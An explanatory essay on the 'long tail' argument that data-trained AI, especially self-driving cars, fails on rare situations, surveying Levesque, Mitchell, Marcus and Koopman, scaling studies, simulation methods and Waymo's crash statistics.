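# The long tail problem: do rare situations defeat AI systems trained on data?

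## What is the long tail problem, and who has argued that it holds AI back?

The long tail problem is the claim that AI systems trained on data fail because training cannot cover the many rare situations of the real world. The name comes from a graph that ranks the kinds of event in a domain from most common to rarest and plots how often each occurs. In many domains, the curve drops steeply and then extends far to the right in a low, nearly flat tail. A long-tailed distribution is one in which many events are each very rare but together are too common, or too serious, to ignore. Driving is the usual example. Almost every minute of driving resembles other minutes, but anyone who drives for long enough will encounter a loose horse, a mattress in the fast lane, or a police officer waving cars through a red light.

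Most current AI learns from examples rather than written descriptions. To make a self-driving car recognize pedestrians, engineers show a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable settings) many pictures and adjust the settings until its answers are right. Such a system is trained on many examples of common situations and few or none of rare ones. If the rare situations are also the dangerous ones, a good average score is poor evidence that the system is safe.

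The computer scientists Hector Levesque and Melanie Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have each made a different version of this argument about AI in general. Levesque's is about sampling, Marcus's is about how neural networks generalise, and Mitchell's is mostly about common sense.

### An average that never settles

Levesque gave the statistical version of the argument in a book excerpt in Nautilus, *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* (2017). He describes what he calls the engineering strategy, which is to get the common cases working, move on to the less common ones, and stop when the system handles, say, 99.9 percent of cases. Children learn to walk roughly this way, on hard floors before sand and ice. Levesque argues that the strategy fails when the distribution is long-tailed, and he uses an imaginary collection of a trillion numbers to show why.

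Someone wants to know the average of the collection and can only draw numbers at random. The true average is 100,000. Nearly all the numbers are tiny, but 1,000 of them are around 100 trillion each, and those few, spread over a trillion entries, account for the whole average. The first ten draws are 2, 1, 1, 54, 2, 1, 3, 1, 934 and 1. After that the sampling goes like this:

| Draws so far | Largest number drawn | Sample average |
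|---|---|---|
| 10 | 934 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | about 1,000 |
| 1 million | 10 billion | about 10,000 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | about 10,000, apparently steady |
| 1 billion and one | 100 trillion | about 100,000 |

By the fourth row, a careful person would think it safe to stop, but their estimate would be off by a factor of ten. This doesn't take much bad luck, because each draw has a one-in-a-billion chance of hitting one of the giant numbers, so a billion draws miss all of them about 37 percent of the time.

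Levesque then treats the numbers as deaths per year under some new technology and compares them with the roughly 36,000 people killed in American traffic in 2012. In 99.9 percent of simulated years, the technology kills far fewer people than that. The average over a billion simulations is 10,000, which still looks like a clear improvement. One more simulation raises the average to 100,000, far more than traffic killed. He grants that nobody can live by considering only the worst conceivable outcomes, but he objects that sampling doesn't show which outcomes are safe to ignore.

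How much Levesque's example proves about a real system depends on how fast harm grows as events become rarer. In the example, which he rightly calls somewhat extreme, each tier of large numbers is a thousand times rarer than the last but ten thousand times bigger, so it adds ten times as much to the average. If each tier were only a hundred times bigger, it would add a tenth as much as the last, and the sample average would settle early and near the truth. A single car crash can kill only so many people, so the tail's share of the harm on the roads must come mostly from something other than the severity of individual crashes.

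### What counts as an edge case

Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about thirty years, describes the long tail in his 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. He writes that the world contains a huge variety of rare events, each so unlikely that it is probably missing from the training data, but so numerous that their combined risk can't be ignored. He compares a severe crash to a lottery win, except that the rare outcome is a large loss instead of a large prize. Someone who studies the results of a million Powerball tickets will probably never see a million-dollar prize, let alone the grand prize, whose odds are about 1 in 292 million.

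Engineers call the troublesome situations edge cases, and Koopman distinguishes several kinds of situation that the term covers. A system's data about road grip might fall into two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. A road that is still damp after rain falls between the clusters, and the system may treat it more or less arbitrarily as fully dry or fully wet. A frozen or flooded road is far outside both clusters, so the system has no basis for a response. Both cases are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the system's training data. A dry road with oil on it, by contrast, belongs to the conditions that the dry-day data were meant to represent, but it is too rare to have appeared in them.

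New combinations of ordinary things are even harder to handle. For example, a self-driving car may encounter a person standing with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross, and go. If the person is a road worker holding a loose pole, the car should stop and wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any good training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but it may not include this combination. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of features, and a scene described by only forty yes-or-no features has about a trillion variants. *AI's challenge of understanding the world* (Mitchell, 2023) describes a real case in which a Tesla kept braking at one spot because a billboard there showed a sheriff holding up a stop sign.

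Koopman therefore defines an edge case as a situation that is missing from the training data or under-represented in it, whether or not people would find it odd. His team once found a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. By his definition, raincoats were an edge case for that system even though they are not rare.

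The definition is useful to engineers, but it creates a problem for the wider argument. Koopman accepts that, equipment faults aside, any mistake by a self-driving car is an edge case by definition. Every such mistake would then confirm the long tail problem, and no observed failure could count against it. The claim can be tested only once someone specifies how many such situations remain, how bad they are, and how quickly their number falls as a system improves.

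People meet edge cases too. Koopman once slowed down for a dog in the middle of the road and a person at the roadside, with a vague sense that something was off. The dog was on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he could not see, and driving between the two would have snagged the leash. He had no experience of that scene, but he noticed it was odd and gave himself time to respond. This comes close to how the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined intelligence at a Santa Fe Institute workshop, as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do." *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises the workshop.

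### Brittleness and common sense

Melanie Mitchell thinks AI lacks that capacity, which she calls common sense. People often cite her as a source of the long tail argument, though her best-known paper on the subject, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), never uses the phrase. She argues there from brittleness, by which she means unpredictable errors in situations that differ from the training data. She attributes brittleness to shortcut learning, in which a network picks up statistical associations that yield correct answers on the training set for the wrong reasons. A later essay of hers describes a network that classified skin lesions accurately but relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because doctors had tended to measure the malignant ones.

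Shortcut learning is a different problem from poor coverage. The lesion network was trained on plenty of malignant lesions, and a hundred times as many photographs from the same clinics would not have made the ruler any less predictive of malignancy. Advocates of the long tail problem blame a lack of data, whereas Mitchell argues that a system can learn the wrong thing from abundant data and that rare cases only expose the mistake.

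Most of the paper concerns four fallacies that she thinks make people overconfident about AI:

- that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence;
- that what is easy for people is easy for machines, and what is hard for people is hard for machines;
- that words such as "understand" or "read", applied to programs and tests, describe what the programs do;
- that intelligence is all in the brain, with the body playing no real part.

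The first fallacy bears directly on rare cases, since it is close to the hope behind Levesque's engineering strategy that handling the common cases is a first step toward handling all of them. The second also matters, because people cope with odd situations using perception and background knowledge they hardly notice, and so they underestimate how much a machine would need. The third explains why a high score on a test named "reading comprehension" can hide trouble with unusual texts. The fallacy about the body is less relevant to rare cases.

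Melanie Mitchell makes the long-tail argument explicitly in her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. According to Athenarium's review of the book, *Seas of ones and zeroes*, she uses self-driving cars to show that no training can prepare a system for everything. The review counts the subtleties of language as part of the same problem. In "The city council refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" means the council, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Readers can tell which is meant because they know how councils and demonstrators behave.

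In an essay for Aeon the same year, reprinted by The Next Web (2021), Mitchell noted that a human driver might plough straight through a pile of snow but will steer round a snowman. Self-driving cars of the time braked for "obstacles" that no person would stop for, and drivers behind ran into them. Mitchell doubted that either more training data or explicit rules for unusual situations would solve this. She argued that the cars needed broad knowledge of the world which they could adapt to new circumstances. The explicit rules she rejected are close to the remedy that Marcus favours.

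Her view in 2026 is less clear. In June, in *Jagged Intelligence* in The Yale Review, she wrote that AI systems still struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data. She cited researchers at Apple who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems, such as the fact that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small. Every model they tested did substantially worse. The tests were done in 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current models. She notes that some current models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. She also quoted Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who is not a sceptic about neural networks, as saying, "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people."

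A few weeks later Mitchell sounded less sure that the question was well posed. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an interview recorded in July, the host reminded her that about five years earlier she had said these machines could not transfer their brilliance to any domain but the one they had trained on. She had been talking about a program that mastered an Atari game and then had to relearn it when someone moved the paddle by a few pixels. Since then, an AI system had solved the mathematician Paul Erdős's long-standing unit distance problem by combining two parts of mathematics in a way that people had hardly tried. Mitchell answered that she did not know how to talk about transfer when a model has been "trained on everything", at least in a field like mathematics. This is a real concession, because the claim that a model fails outside its training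 data is hard to test if nobody can say what lies outside that data.

### Marcus and the training space

Gary Marcus has held his position the longest and changed it the least. In *Deep Learning* (2018), he describes the experiments behind it, which he ran in 1997 and published in 1998. He trained small three-layer networks on a very simple function, the identity function, where the output equals the input. He wrote the numbers in binary, with one input unit and one output unit for each digit, and trained the networks only on even numbers.

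The networks learned their examples and also got some unseen even numbers right, but they failed every time on odd numbers. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network would return 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the last output unit never had to switch on during training, and it learned to stay off. What the network learned about the other digits did not carry over to that one. Adding hidden units or layers did not help. Marcus concluded that such networks interpolate within a cloud of points around their examples, which he named the training space, and cannot extrapolate beyond it.

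The experiment supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, the rule "copy the other digits and end with 0" fits the even numbers the network had seen exactly as well as "copy all the digits" does. People prefer the second rule because they expect all the digits to work alike. The experiment shows that these networks lacked that human assumption, but leaves open whether a larger system could acquire such assumptions from broader experience. Second, odd numbers are not rare, since they make up half of all whole numbers. The experiment concerns data unlike the training set, so it bears on the long tail only if rare situations also tend to be unlike the training set.

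Marcus supplied something like that step in *Deep Learning*, writing about the systems of 2018. He allowed that with infinite data and computing power there might be little need for any other technique, but data are never infinite, so systems must constantly generalise beyond what they have seen. He pointed to work by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who inserted distracting sentences into passages on a reading test and found that the average accuracy of sixteen models fell from 75 to 36 percent. He also listed questions that he thought lay essentially outside deep learning's scope, such as whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt. Today's chatbots answer such questions without trouble. They also handle the examples in a paper published two years later, including one in which the language model GPT-2 gave seventeen as the number of frogs on a log after two of six had left and three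 had joined.

Marcus has been more careful to say what has changed in driving. His August 2023 post, *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*, reprints a 2016 interview in which he said that the cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto but had difficulty with snow, rain or anything they had not seen before. By 2023 he conceded that snow and rain were less of a problem, but he said that edge cases remained and gave the new example of a driverless car that had got stuck in concrete in San Francisco. Earlier edge cases had become routine, as believers in more data would expect, but new ones kept appearing, as Marcus had expected.

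Marcus made the argument most bluntly about a year later, in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*. He discusses a crash, analysed by the Wall Street Journal, in which a car hit an overturned double trailer. Koopman told the newspaper that the system had not been trained on pictures of an overturned double trailer and could not identify it, whereas a person would have seen that something big was in the way. Marcus sees this as the same defect he described in 1998. He writes that neural networks have no good way of acquiring sufficiently general abstractions, and that nobody who understands this can think human-level AI is close.

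### Would rules do better?

Marcus wants a system that follows a general rule, in this case not to run into big things. Such a rule contains a variable, so it applies to anything big and in the way, at any angle, regardless of how many overturned trailers were in the training data. Marcus illustrates the idea with the English past tense, which he studied with the psychologist Steven Pinker in the 1990s. In their account, people store irregular verbs such as "sing" and "sang" by similarity and handle the rest with a rule, add "-ed", which works even on a verb that nobody has heard before, as in Pinker's example that Yeltsin "outgorbacheved" Gorbachev.

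*The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) sets out the full proposal, a hybrid that would combine neural networks with large stores of knowledge, some of it abstract and causal, with explicit reasoning, and with an internal model of the world. The system would update this model as things happen, much as a video game keeps track of where each character is and what it is carrying. Marcus's aim is robustness, which means that a system keeps working acceptably in unusual or changed conditions. Without such internal models, he predicted, AI systems "will forever resemble GPT-2", right about some things and never dependable. The prediction has failed as a forecast of what language models would be able to do, but its claim about dependability is still disputed.

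The earlier history of AI gives some reason to doubt the remedy. Mitchell points out that expert systems, the rule-based programs that companies bought in the 1980s, turned out to be brittle as well. The experts who wrote the rules relied on background knowledge they didn't know they were using, so they never wrote it down. Yejin Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, agrees that AI is brittle because it lacks common sense, but she too sees fundamental limitations in using formal logic to supply it.

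A car can follow the rule "Don't run into big things" only if it recognises that a big thing is there, and on Koopman's account that recognition failed with the trailer. The rule also has its own long tail of exceptions. A bank of steam over a manhole is big but harmless, and a heap of snow may be harmless or may have a wall inside it. A car that always obeyed the rule would brake for all of these, and Mitchell's snowman essay described the same fault of needless braking.

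Marcus can fairly reply that he is not asking for a return to expert systems. His hybrid would use learning to perceive and to help gather knowledge, and he says he wants to pursue the old concerns with modern techniques. But its rules can be no more reliable than the learned perception that supplies their inputs. The 2020 paper makes a good case that abstraction would help with rare situations. It does much less to show how a machine would acquire the right abstractions, and their exceptions, in a setting as untidy as a street.

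### The argument in premises

Put together from these authors, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The world is long-tailed. In open settings such as roads, hospitals and conversation, many situations are each very rare.
2. Systems that learn from data are reliable only near their training data.
3. No feasible dataset covers the tail.
4. The tail matters in total: its situations are together frequent enough, or harmful enough, to decide whether a system is fit for use.

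If all four hold, a system that learns from data will fail too often or too badly where failure matters, however well it does on common cases.

Few people dispute the first premise for driving or language, but it does not hold everywhere. Marcus himself limits his argument to open domains and excludes closed ones such as Go, where the rules never change.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which also attracts most of the disagreement. Marcus thinks it reflects something inherent in how neural networks learn. The unit distance result counts against a strong form of the premise, because the model combined familiar parts in a new way, which is what Koopman finds hardest for cars. But a model can try any number of wrong paths before it finds a proof, and Mitchell says she does not know how many this one tried, whereas a car approaching an overturned trailer gets one attempt. There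 is also no agreed measure of "near", especially for models trained on much of what people have ever written.

Taken literally, the third premise is hard to dispute, and Koopman regards the number of edge cases as practically infinite. But how much of the tail a dataset must cover depends on how far a system can generalise from it, so anyone who rejects the second premise has little reason to worry about the third. Advocates of larger models reject both premises.

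The fourth premise can fail in several ways. Society might make rare situations less common instead of training AI to handle them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks quotes, with open disbelief, the AI researcher Andrew Ng's suggestion that rather than build AI to cope with people on pogo sticks in the road, "we should partner with the government to ask people to be lawful and considerate". Cars might also refer hard cases to remote human staff, as driverless fleets already do. And some failures may be tolerable, since human drivers fail too. Koopman stresses the tail, but he says that safety never required catching every edge case, only enough of them that people will accept the remaining risk. He thinks that point is easily a decade away, if it can be reached at all.

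## Can more data, larger models and simulation cover the rare cases?

A simple mathematical model shows how much a system would gain from more data if it could handle only the types of situation it had already met. The model's numbers are illustrative and do not come from any real road. Suppose that the k-th most common type of situation has a probability of about 0.61/k², where the factor 0.61 makes the probabilities add up to one. The second most common type is then a quarter as likely as the most common, and the third a ninth as likely. These three types account for about 83 percent of encounters, and infinitely many rarer types make up the rest.

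The unseen share is the fraction of future encounters whose type is absent from the training data. A type with probability p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of not appearing in n encounters, so the chance that the next encounter is the first of that type is p × (1 − p)ⁿ. Summing this over all types gives the unseen share, which is about 0.69/√n for large n. That is about 7 in 10,000 after a million encounters and 7 in 100,000 after 100 million.

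With a hundred times as much data, each encounter is thus a tenth as likely to be of a new type. But a company whose cars improve will usually put more of them on the road. If yearly exposure also grows a hundredfold, from a million encounters to 100 million, the fleet will meet about 7,000 new types a year instead of about 700. There will be ten times as many strange incidents to report even though each ride is safer. A growing collection of odd failures is therefore weak evidence that the cars are getting worse.

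The result depends heavily on how fast the probabilities fall. Hutter studied a more general version of this model in *Learning Curve Theory* (2021). His formula implies that if the probabilities fall as 1/k^1.1 instead of 1/k², a hundred times as much data cuts the unseen share by only about a third. Nobody has measured the exponent for road situations, because there is no agreed way to count their types.

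It also depends on an assumption about learning. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) spells out that Hutter's learner memorises perfectly, so only unseen items cause errors. This is too optimistic, because real networks rarely master something from a single example. The model is also too pessimistic about generalisation, because it assumes that nothing learned from one type helps with another, so a car that had encountered a horse on the road would be no better prepared for a cow.

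Advocates of scaling deny this. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) contrasts Hutter's model with artificial data generated by a hierarchy of shared rules. On the artificial data, the learner's error stays high until the learner has enough data to infer the rules, and then drops quickly. If traffic resembles this data, the number of rare situations matters much less than the number of rules behind them.

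### Rare events as training data

Rare events are hard to learn from even when the data contain them, a problem Liu and Feng (2022) describe in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*. A network learns by repeatedly adjusting its settings based on batches of examples. If one example in a million is safety-critical, almost every batch contains none, and random variation in ordinary driving obscures the useful signal. Under the simplifying assumptions of their proof, the variance of each adjustment is at least a million times what it would be if engineers could remove the ordinary examples.

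Engineers can try to do that, but first they have to decide which examples are critical. Liu and Feng point out that crashes alone are not enough, because the network must also be trained on near misses. Even a recording that ends in a crash may be uneventful until the last few seconds.

Estimating how often a rare event occurs also takes many samples. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) state that plain sampling needs about 1/(p × ε²) samples to estimate a probability p to within a relative error ε. For a one-in-a-million event and an error of 10 percent, that is 100 million samples. They would contain about 100 occurrences, a count that typically varies by about 10, or 10 percent, by chance.

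O'Kelly's team needed fewer runs because they simulated dangerous traffic more often than it really occurs, then corrected the estimate to account for this. On a simulated highway, this method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. That is a useful gain, but a twentyfold reduction from 100 million runs still leaves five million, and the correction is only as accurate as the assumed model of normal traffic.

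Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, add another source of noise. On an ordinary road a driver often has several good options, such as changing lanes or staying put, and the recording shows only the one the driver took. These arbitrary choices therefore keep altering a network that has already mastered ordinary driving, and they drown out what it learns from the occasional rare scene. In their model, with a 1/k² tail, error falls only as the fourth root of the amount of data, so a hundredfold increase in data cuts error about threefold instead of tenfold. Both work at Mobileye, which sells a rival to the approach they criticise. Their proof also allows the correct answers to the rare examples to be random and independent of each other, so learning one rare example need not help with the next. Hutter's model makes the same assumption.

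### The limits of fixing each surprise

The usual way to improve a product is to run it, see what fails and fix that. In a NASA workshop talk, *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) used two imaginary cases to show when this stops working for cars. In both, a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles.

In the first case, 100 kinds of surprise each occur once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing turns up every kind about ten times, and with luck the developer fixes them all. In the second case, 100,000 kinds each occur once in 100 billion miles, and the same amount of testing turns up about 1 percent of them. Fixing every one of those only increases the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

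Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail ceiling. The two cars have identical records at first, but the developer can tell them apart later by counting how often the same kinds of surprise recur. If a thousand surprises are nearly all different, most of the danger has yet to be found, but it is a good sign if they keep falling into the same hundred kinds. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which introduces his paper "The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling", Koopman concluded that a car must be able to detect that it is facing a surprise and stay safe while it cannot determine what to do.

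In *What's hard about long tails*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one participant points out that people build enormous pieces of software by releasing them with bugs and fixing the bugs as they appear. Another replies that such software is still full of bugs and does not need to be highly reliable. That seems right about web services, but cars do need to be highly reliable. A better objection to Koopman's second case is that it assumes each fix cures only one kind of surprise. Retraining a network on an overturned trailer might also help it with an overturned bus, though how much it helps would have to be measured.

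### What the scaling studies measured

In January 2026, Elon Musk wrote that safe unsupervised driving needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data because "Reality has a super long tail of complexity," according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). Tesla had a little over 7 billion miles at the time and passed 10 billion by May. Carscoops' *Musk Said 10 Billion Miles Would Crack 'Safe Unsupervised' FSD* reported that an unsupervised version still appeared far off then. In the 1/k² model, going from 7 to 10 billion miles would cut the unseen share by only about a sixth, so there was little reason to expect a threshold at 10 billion.

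A scaling law is a measured pattern in how a model's error falls as computing power, data or model size grows. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, the driverless taxi company, looked for one in driving. They trained 84 models, with between 0.9 million and 118 million adjustable settings, on 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each model received a map of the road, the state of the traffic lights and five seconds of movement by nearby road users, and predicted the next eleven seconds for eight road users at once. The models predicted small movements much as a language model predicts words.

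Prediction error followed a rough power law, falling by about the same proportion with each doubling of the computing used in training. This held over amounts of computing that spanned a little more than a hundredfold. The best models were about fifty times smaller than a language model trained with the same computing, and they needed a lot of data for their size. The team suspects that this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a great deal of it to learn the less common kinds.

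A power law plus a constant also fitted the results much better than a power law alone, and the constant may be a floor below which the error cannot go. Part of that floor could come from real unpredictability, since nobody can tell from any amount of data whether a stranger is about to turn left. The team thinks it more likely comes from the study's limited dataset, overlapping training examples and simplified description of each scene, in which case better data would lower it.

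Good prediction doesn't guarantee good driving, so the researchers also had their models drive a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. The simulation was closed-loop, meaning that surrounding traffic reacts to the tested car, although some of the traffic here only replayed recordings. A run counted as a failure if the car collided, or if it got much further or much less far along its route than the human driver had. Failures fell as computing grew, along a similar curve. Baniodeh and colleagues warn that their range of computing was too narrow to establish a power law for failures. Waymo omits this caution in its own summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, and writes that developers "can begin to know with certainty" that more and better data and larger models will improve performance.

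The failure count weights excessive caution and collisions equally, so a model could improve its score considerably by hesitating less at junctions and still be unable to handle an overturned trailer. The team chose test scenarios for being interesting and varied, but a situation that arises once in 100 million miles would appear in such a test at most once, and failing it would barely change the total. The results are good evidence that scale improves driving in situations common enough to test, but they don't show how much it helps in rarer ones.

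A study led by the chipmaker NVIDIA found less benefit from more data. In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a simple network to plan a path directly from camera images, using datasets of 16 to 8,192 hours. Its predictions kept improving up to the largest dataset, but each gain required more data than the last, and a further 5 percent improvement would have taken an estimated 273,000 more hours. A larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to match the smaller one's accuracy at 8,192. But in closed-loop simulation on quiet highways, driving stopped improving beyond 256 hours of training data, and the car left the drivable area about once per kilometre.

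They attribute this partly to human drivers staying near the middle of the lane. Recordings of human driving seldom show how to recover from drifting away from it, so a small error puts the network in a situation its training never covered. By Koopman's definition, a car slightly off-centre was an edge case for this network, and thousands more hours of competent human driving would hardly have covered it. Waymo had far more data and a different design, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other. They suggest that the choice of data matters as well as the amount. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding rare scenarios worked better than adding random ones.

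### Reaching situations that nobody recorded

A developer can add recordings of rare situations only if it has them. For situations it hasn't recorded, Waymo describes three methods, two of them in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026).

One approach is to borrow general knowledge from vision-language models, which learn from vast numbers of images and texts, mostly unrelated to driving, and can answer questions about a picture. Waymo uses one, trained with Google's Gemini, to interpret scenes far outside the normal driving data, such as a police officer giving hand signals at a crash. This training provides something close to the broad knowledge that Mitchell said cars would need. The company finds these models too slow and too poor at judging space to control a car, so a faster system drives and the vision-language model supplies hints. The hints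 help only if the driving follows them, and *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (March 2026) reports that this link was still weak. Its dataset has a thousand nine-second scenes, chosen largely for bad weather, roadworks, closures and accidents.

Another method is to generate rare scenes artificially. In February 2026 Waymo announced its World Model, which generates matching camera and lidar data (lidar measures distance with lasers). It builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a large, varied collection of videos, so it can depict things that Waymo's fleet has never encountered. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume and a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Engineers can describe the scene they want in plain language or convert a dashcam video into a simulation.

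Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation "only tests things you have thought of", and that objection applies to a typed request for an elephant. It applies less to dashcam footage, which brings in oddities that no engineer imagined. Waymo gave no figures for how much the generated scenes improve its driving. Other work offers some evidence that the general approach works. *AutoAgent0* (October 2026) describes a system called World Engine that improved a driving model with further training on reconstructed dangerous encounters. The paper also cites tests in which driving models did persistently worse on rare versions of otherwise matched routes.

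The remaining method is closed-loop simulation on a very large scale, in which the traffic reacts to the car being tested. If a recorded car cuts across three lanes and the tested car brakes, the other vehicles in a plain replay still move as they did in the recording, and the engineers learn little about what would have followed. When the traffic reacts, the tested car can try different responses and learn from the results, including recoveries that human drivers rarely demonstrate. Waymo writes of tens of billions of simulated miles.

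All of this depends on how realistic the simulator is. In *Simulator realism* (2025), Raquel Urtasun, the founder of the self-driving truck company Waabi, reported a realism score of 99.7 percent for her company's simulator. The measure compares the path a car takes in simulation with real-world data, according to BetaKit's *Waabi develops realism metric to gauge reliability of autonomous vehicle simulators*. It can therefore test the simulator only where there is a real drive for comparison, and the scenes that people most need to simulate are the least likely to have one.

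### One network, or a network with a checker?

Developers also disagree about how far to trust a learned system once it is on the road. An end-to-end system is a single neural network that turns raw sensor data directly into driving commands. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had found pure end-to-end systems "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*).

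Waymo has moved to fewer and larger networks, but it adds an independent validation layer. This layer checks every path the main system proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks any that would break a limit or risk a collision. In a 2018 talk, Koopman recommended a similar pairing, but his checker was simple conventional software that engineers could verify by the usual methods. Waymo's checker is itself based on AI, so it may have edge cases of its own.

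Tesla argues for the single network partly because of the long tail. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* covers an October 2025 post by Ashok Elluswamy, who runs the company's self-driving software. The blogger qwagrox reproduces what appears to be the text in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*. Elluswamy grants that separate modules may be easier to build and debug at first. But he argues that the boundaries between seeing, predicting and planning are ill-defined, that "codifying human values is incredibly difficult", and that one network scales easily to "the fat and long tail of real-world robotics". His argument has some merit, because when a module passes on only a list of recognised objects, the planner has no information about anything the module failed to recognise.

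Wayve and Waabi, which also build end-to-end systems, agree with Waymo that data alone will not deliver safety, and differ from it mainly over where to put the safeguard. Alex Kendall, who heads Wayve, a British firm, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that developers can't "just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He wants a network that is end-to-end and also safe by design. Waabi advertises a "single, verifiable end-to-end AI model", and in an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International it rejected "black box" systems as impossible to verify and unable to generalise to unseen situations. Axios notes that strict standards would favour Waymo, which has a long head start, but that fast progress in AI could still prove Waymo wrong.

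### Proofs that were in nobody's training data

The best evidence that learned systems can go beyond their training data comes from mathematics. After the unit distance result of May 2026, an OpenAI model solved ten major open problems that summer, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. One concerned quantum parallel repetition. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) recalls spending a couple of years on it in graduate school. In October the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in "The Mathocalypse" about OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of approximate computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a Quanta newsletter, that 10,000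 OpenAI agents also resolved the Navier-Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow.

Nobody had found these proofs before, so no model can have memorised them. They refute the strong claim that a learned system can only interpolate among its examples. They also suggest that Hutter's assumption that nothing carries over from one case to another is far too pessimistic for large models.

Successes in mathematics are much weaker evidence about reliability, because a model can check and retry a proof, while a car gets one attempt. If a model finds a valid proof in 1 percent of its attempts, and a checker discards the rest, 500 independent attempts give it a better than 99 percent chance of success. But a car that handled odd situations correctly 99 percent of the time would be unfit for the road. Failed proofs also do little harm. Mowshowitz quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the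 company tried other major problems without success, and the only cost was computing.

Simulation gives a car some chance to retry, but only before the real encounter. The validation layer acts as a kind of checker, but it can use only what the car has perceived, whereas a proof checker works from a complete statement of the problem.

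## How have driverless cars coped with rare situations?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel, most of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that, compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, they had 95 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury, 82 percent fewer causing any injury and 93 percent fewer injuring pedestrians. Waymo had earlier reported a reduction in serious crashes of 92 percent over its first 170 million miles and, in its June 2026 release, 94 percent over 220 million.

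The crash counts come from reports that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency. Waymo calculates the human rate from police records in the same counties, giving more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for crashes with any injury, but not for serious crashes. Both counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

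By Waymo's figures, its taxis had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere between about 85 and 99 percent, and Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to draw firm conclusions about deaths alone. Even an 85 percent reduction would be a large improvement. It weakens the fourth premise of the long tail argument, at least for city streets, because whatever rare situations the taxis mishandled there led to far less serious harm than the ordinary mistakes of human drivers would have done.

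The comparison has limits, some of which Waymo acknowledges. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars, so a sober, attentive person in a new car would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that nobody has good figures for how many miles such people drive. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles. Its taxis had 92 percent fewer injury claims than cars of all ages and 90 percent fewer than cars built between 2018 and 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the gap. Analysts also object that the taxis drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

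The crashes that the comparison leaves out matter more for the long tail. It excludes freeways and counts only crashes in which something touched a Waymo. Either rule would omit a crash described in Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. One rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo taxi onto a San Francisco freeway that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

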